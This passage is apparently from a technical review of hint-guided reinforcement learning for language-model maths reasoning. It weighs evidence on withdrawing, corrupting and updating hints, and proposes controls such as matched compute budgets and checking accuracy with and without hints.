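Another possible explanation is that fixed hints made the problems too easy, even if the model did not depend on them. The model already solved these problems up to 40% of the time, and a hint with the key steps could raise that close to 100%. At 99% hinted success, only 15% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a failure, so the model would learn little from training with fixed hints. The share of groups in which every rollout succeeded would show how likely this explanation is.

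The gap may also be partly noise. The paper reports 60.4% for hints made of the first quarter of the solution, and 58.8% for nearly the same method in a separate comparison. That 1.6-point difference is almost as large as the effect of withdrawing the hint.

The appendix also trains models on deliberately corrupted hints. The next table shows some of the results, again measured without hints.

| Hints in training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
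| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 44.0 | 88.5 |
| Correct | 54.5 | 91.3 |
| Half of them corrupted | 52.8 | 90.3 |
| Steps chosen by random scores | 50.8 | 88.6 |
| Contradictory | 50.6 | 88.9 |

The paper calls these losses modest and attributes their size to the reward, which penalises the model for following a bad hint to a wrong answer. Most of the gain remained on AIME, but on MATH500 random scores removed nearly all of it. Since the hints disappear after six visits and the model could already solve these problems some of the time, it may have learned mainly from its unhinted attempts. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning without hints would show whether contradictory hints are worse than none, but the paper doesn't report that control for this model. A more direct test of dependence on hints would be to give the trained model a wrong hint and check whether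 it follows it.

Updating hints during training is also a separate choice from withdrawing them. On the 4,500 hard problems, Liao and colleagues compared level-2 hints that the model wrote before training with hints that it rewrote as it improved. Accuracy was 55.4% with the old hints and 58.3% with the updated ones. Using ten old hints per problem in turn closed only about a third of the gap. However, POPE worked well on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with fixed prefixes and an equal mix of hinted and unhinted prompts.

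The form of the hint probably accounts for part of this. A prefix from a correct solution stays correct throughout training, but a plan that the untrained model wrote may be poor. Rewriting the plan may help simply because the model has become better at writing plans. In shorter runs with level-3 hints, which contain more of the solution, results with old and new hints differed by only 0.1 points. Response length may also matter, because Liao and colleagues limited responses in these experiments to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the backtracking that Qu and colleagues think makes a fixed prefix sufficient. Qu and colleagues compared POPE with training without hints, not with changing prefixes, so their results don't show that a fixed prefix is better.

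### Checks during a training run

The most useful check is to measure accuracy with and without hints at regular intervals, on both the training problems and new ones. SAGE and ADHint do part of this automatically because they start with unhinted attempts. If hinted accuracy rises while unhinted accuracy stays flat, shortening the hints in response to the hinted gains will probably bring back groups in which every attempt fails.

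The test set has to be large enough to detect the effect of withdrawing the hint. With 500 problems, one attempt at each and an accuracy of about 20%, the standard error is 1.8 points, as large as PieceHint's gain from withdrawal. Several attempts per problem and several training runs would make the estimate more reliable.

Pass@k can show losses that don't appear in single-attempt accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, average pass@2048 on AIME was 65.6% before training, 28.9% after training without hints and 35.6% with their method. Pass@1 rose slightly in both cases. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. Part of the drop may only mean that the trained model's answers are less varied. With 64 attempts, random guessing succeeds 6% of the time, so a smaller k better measures what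 the model can solve.

The control without hints should get the same computing budget as the hinted method. ADHint comes close, since it and its GRPO control both used 16 rollouts per problem, but ADHint trained for 8.6 hours and GRPO for 6.9. Xie and colleagues' method needed fewer rollouts per update than its unhinted control in the first quarter of training, but a 120-billion-parameter model had to write the hints first. SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, so a fair control might give GRPO about 18 rollouts per problem instead of eight.

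A further control should isolate the effect of withdrawal by keeping the same share of unhinted rollouts but never shortening the hints. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, this control would use 75% dropout and fix the remaining hints at 90% of the solution. If a model trained this way did just as well, the benefit would come from the unhinted rollouts, and the shortening schedule would be unnecessary.
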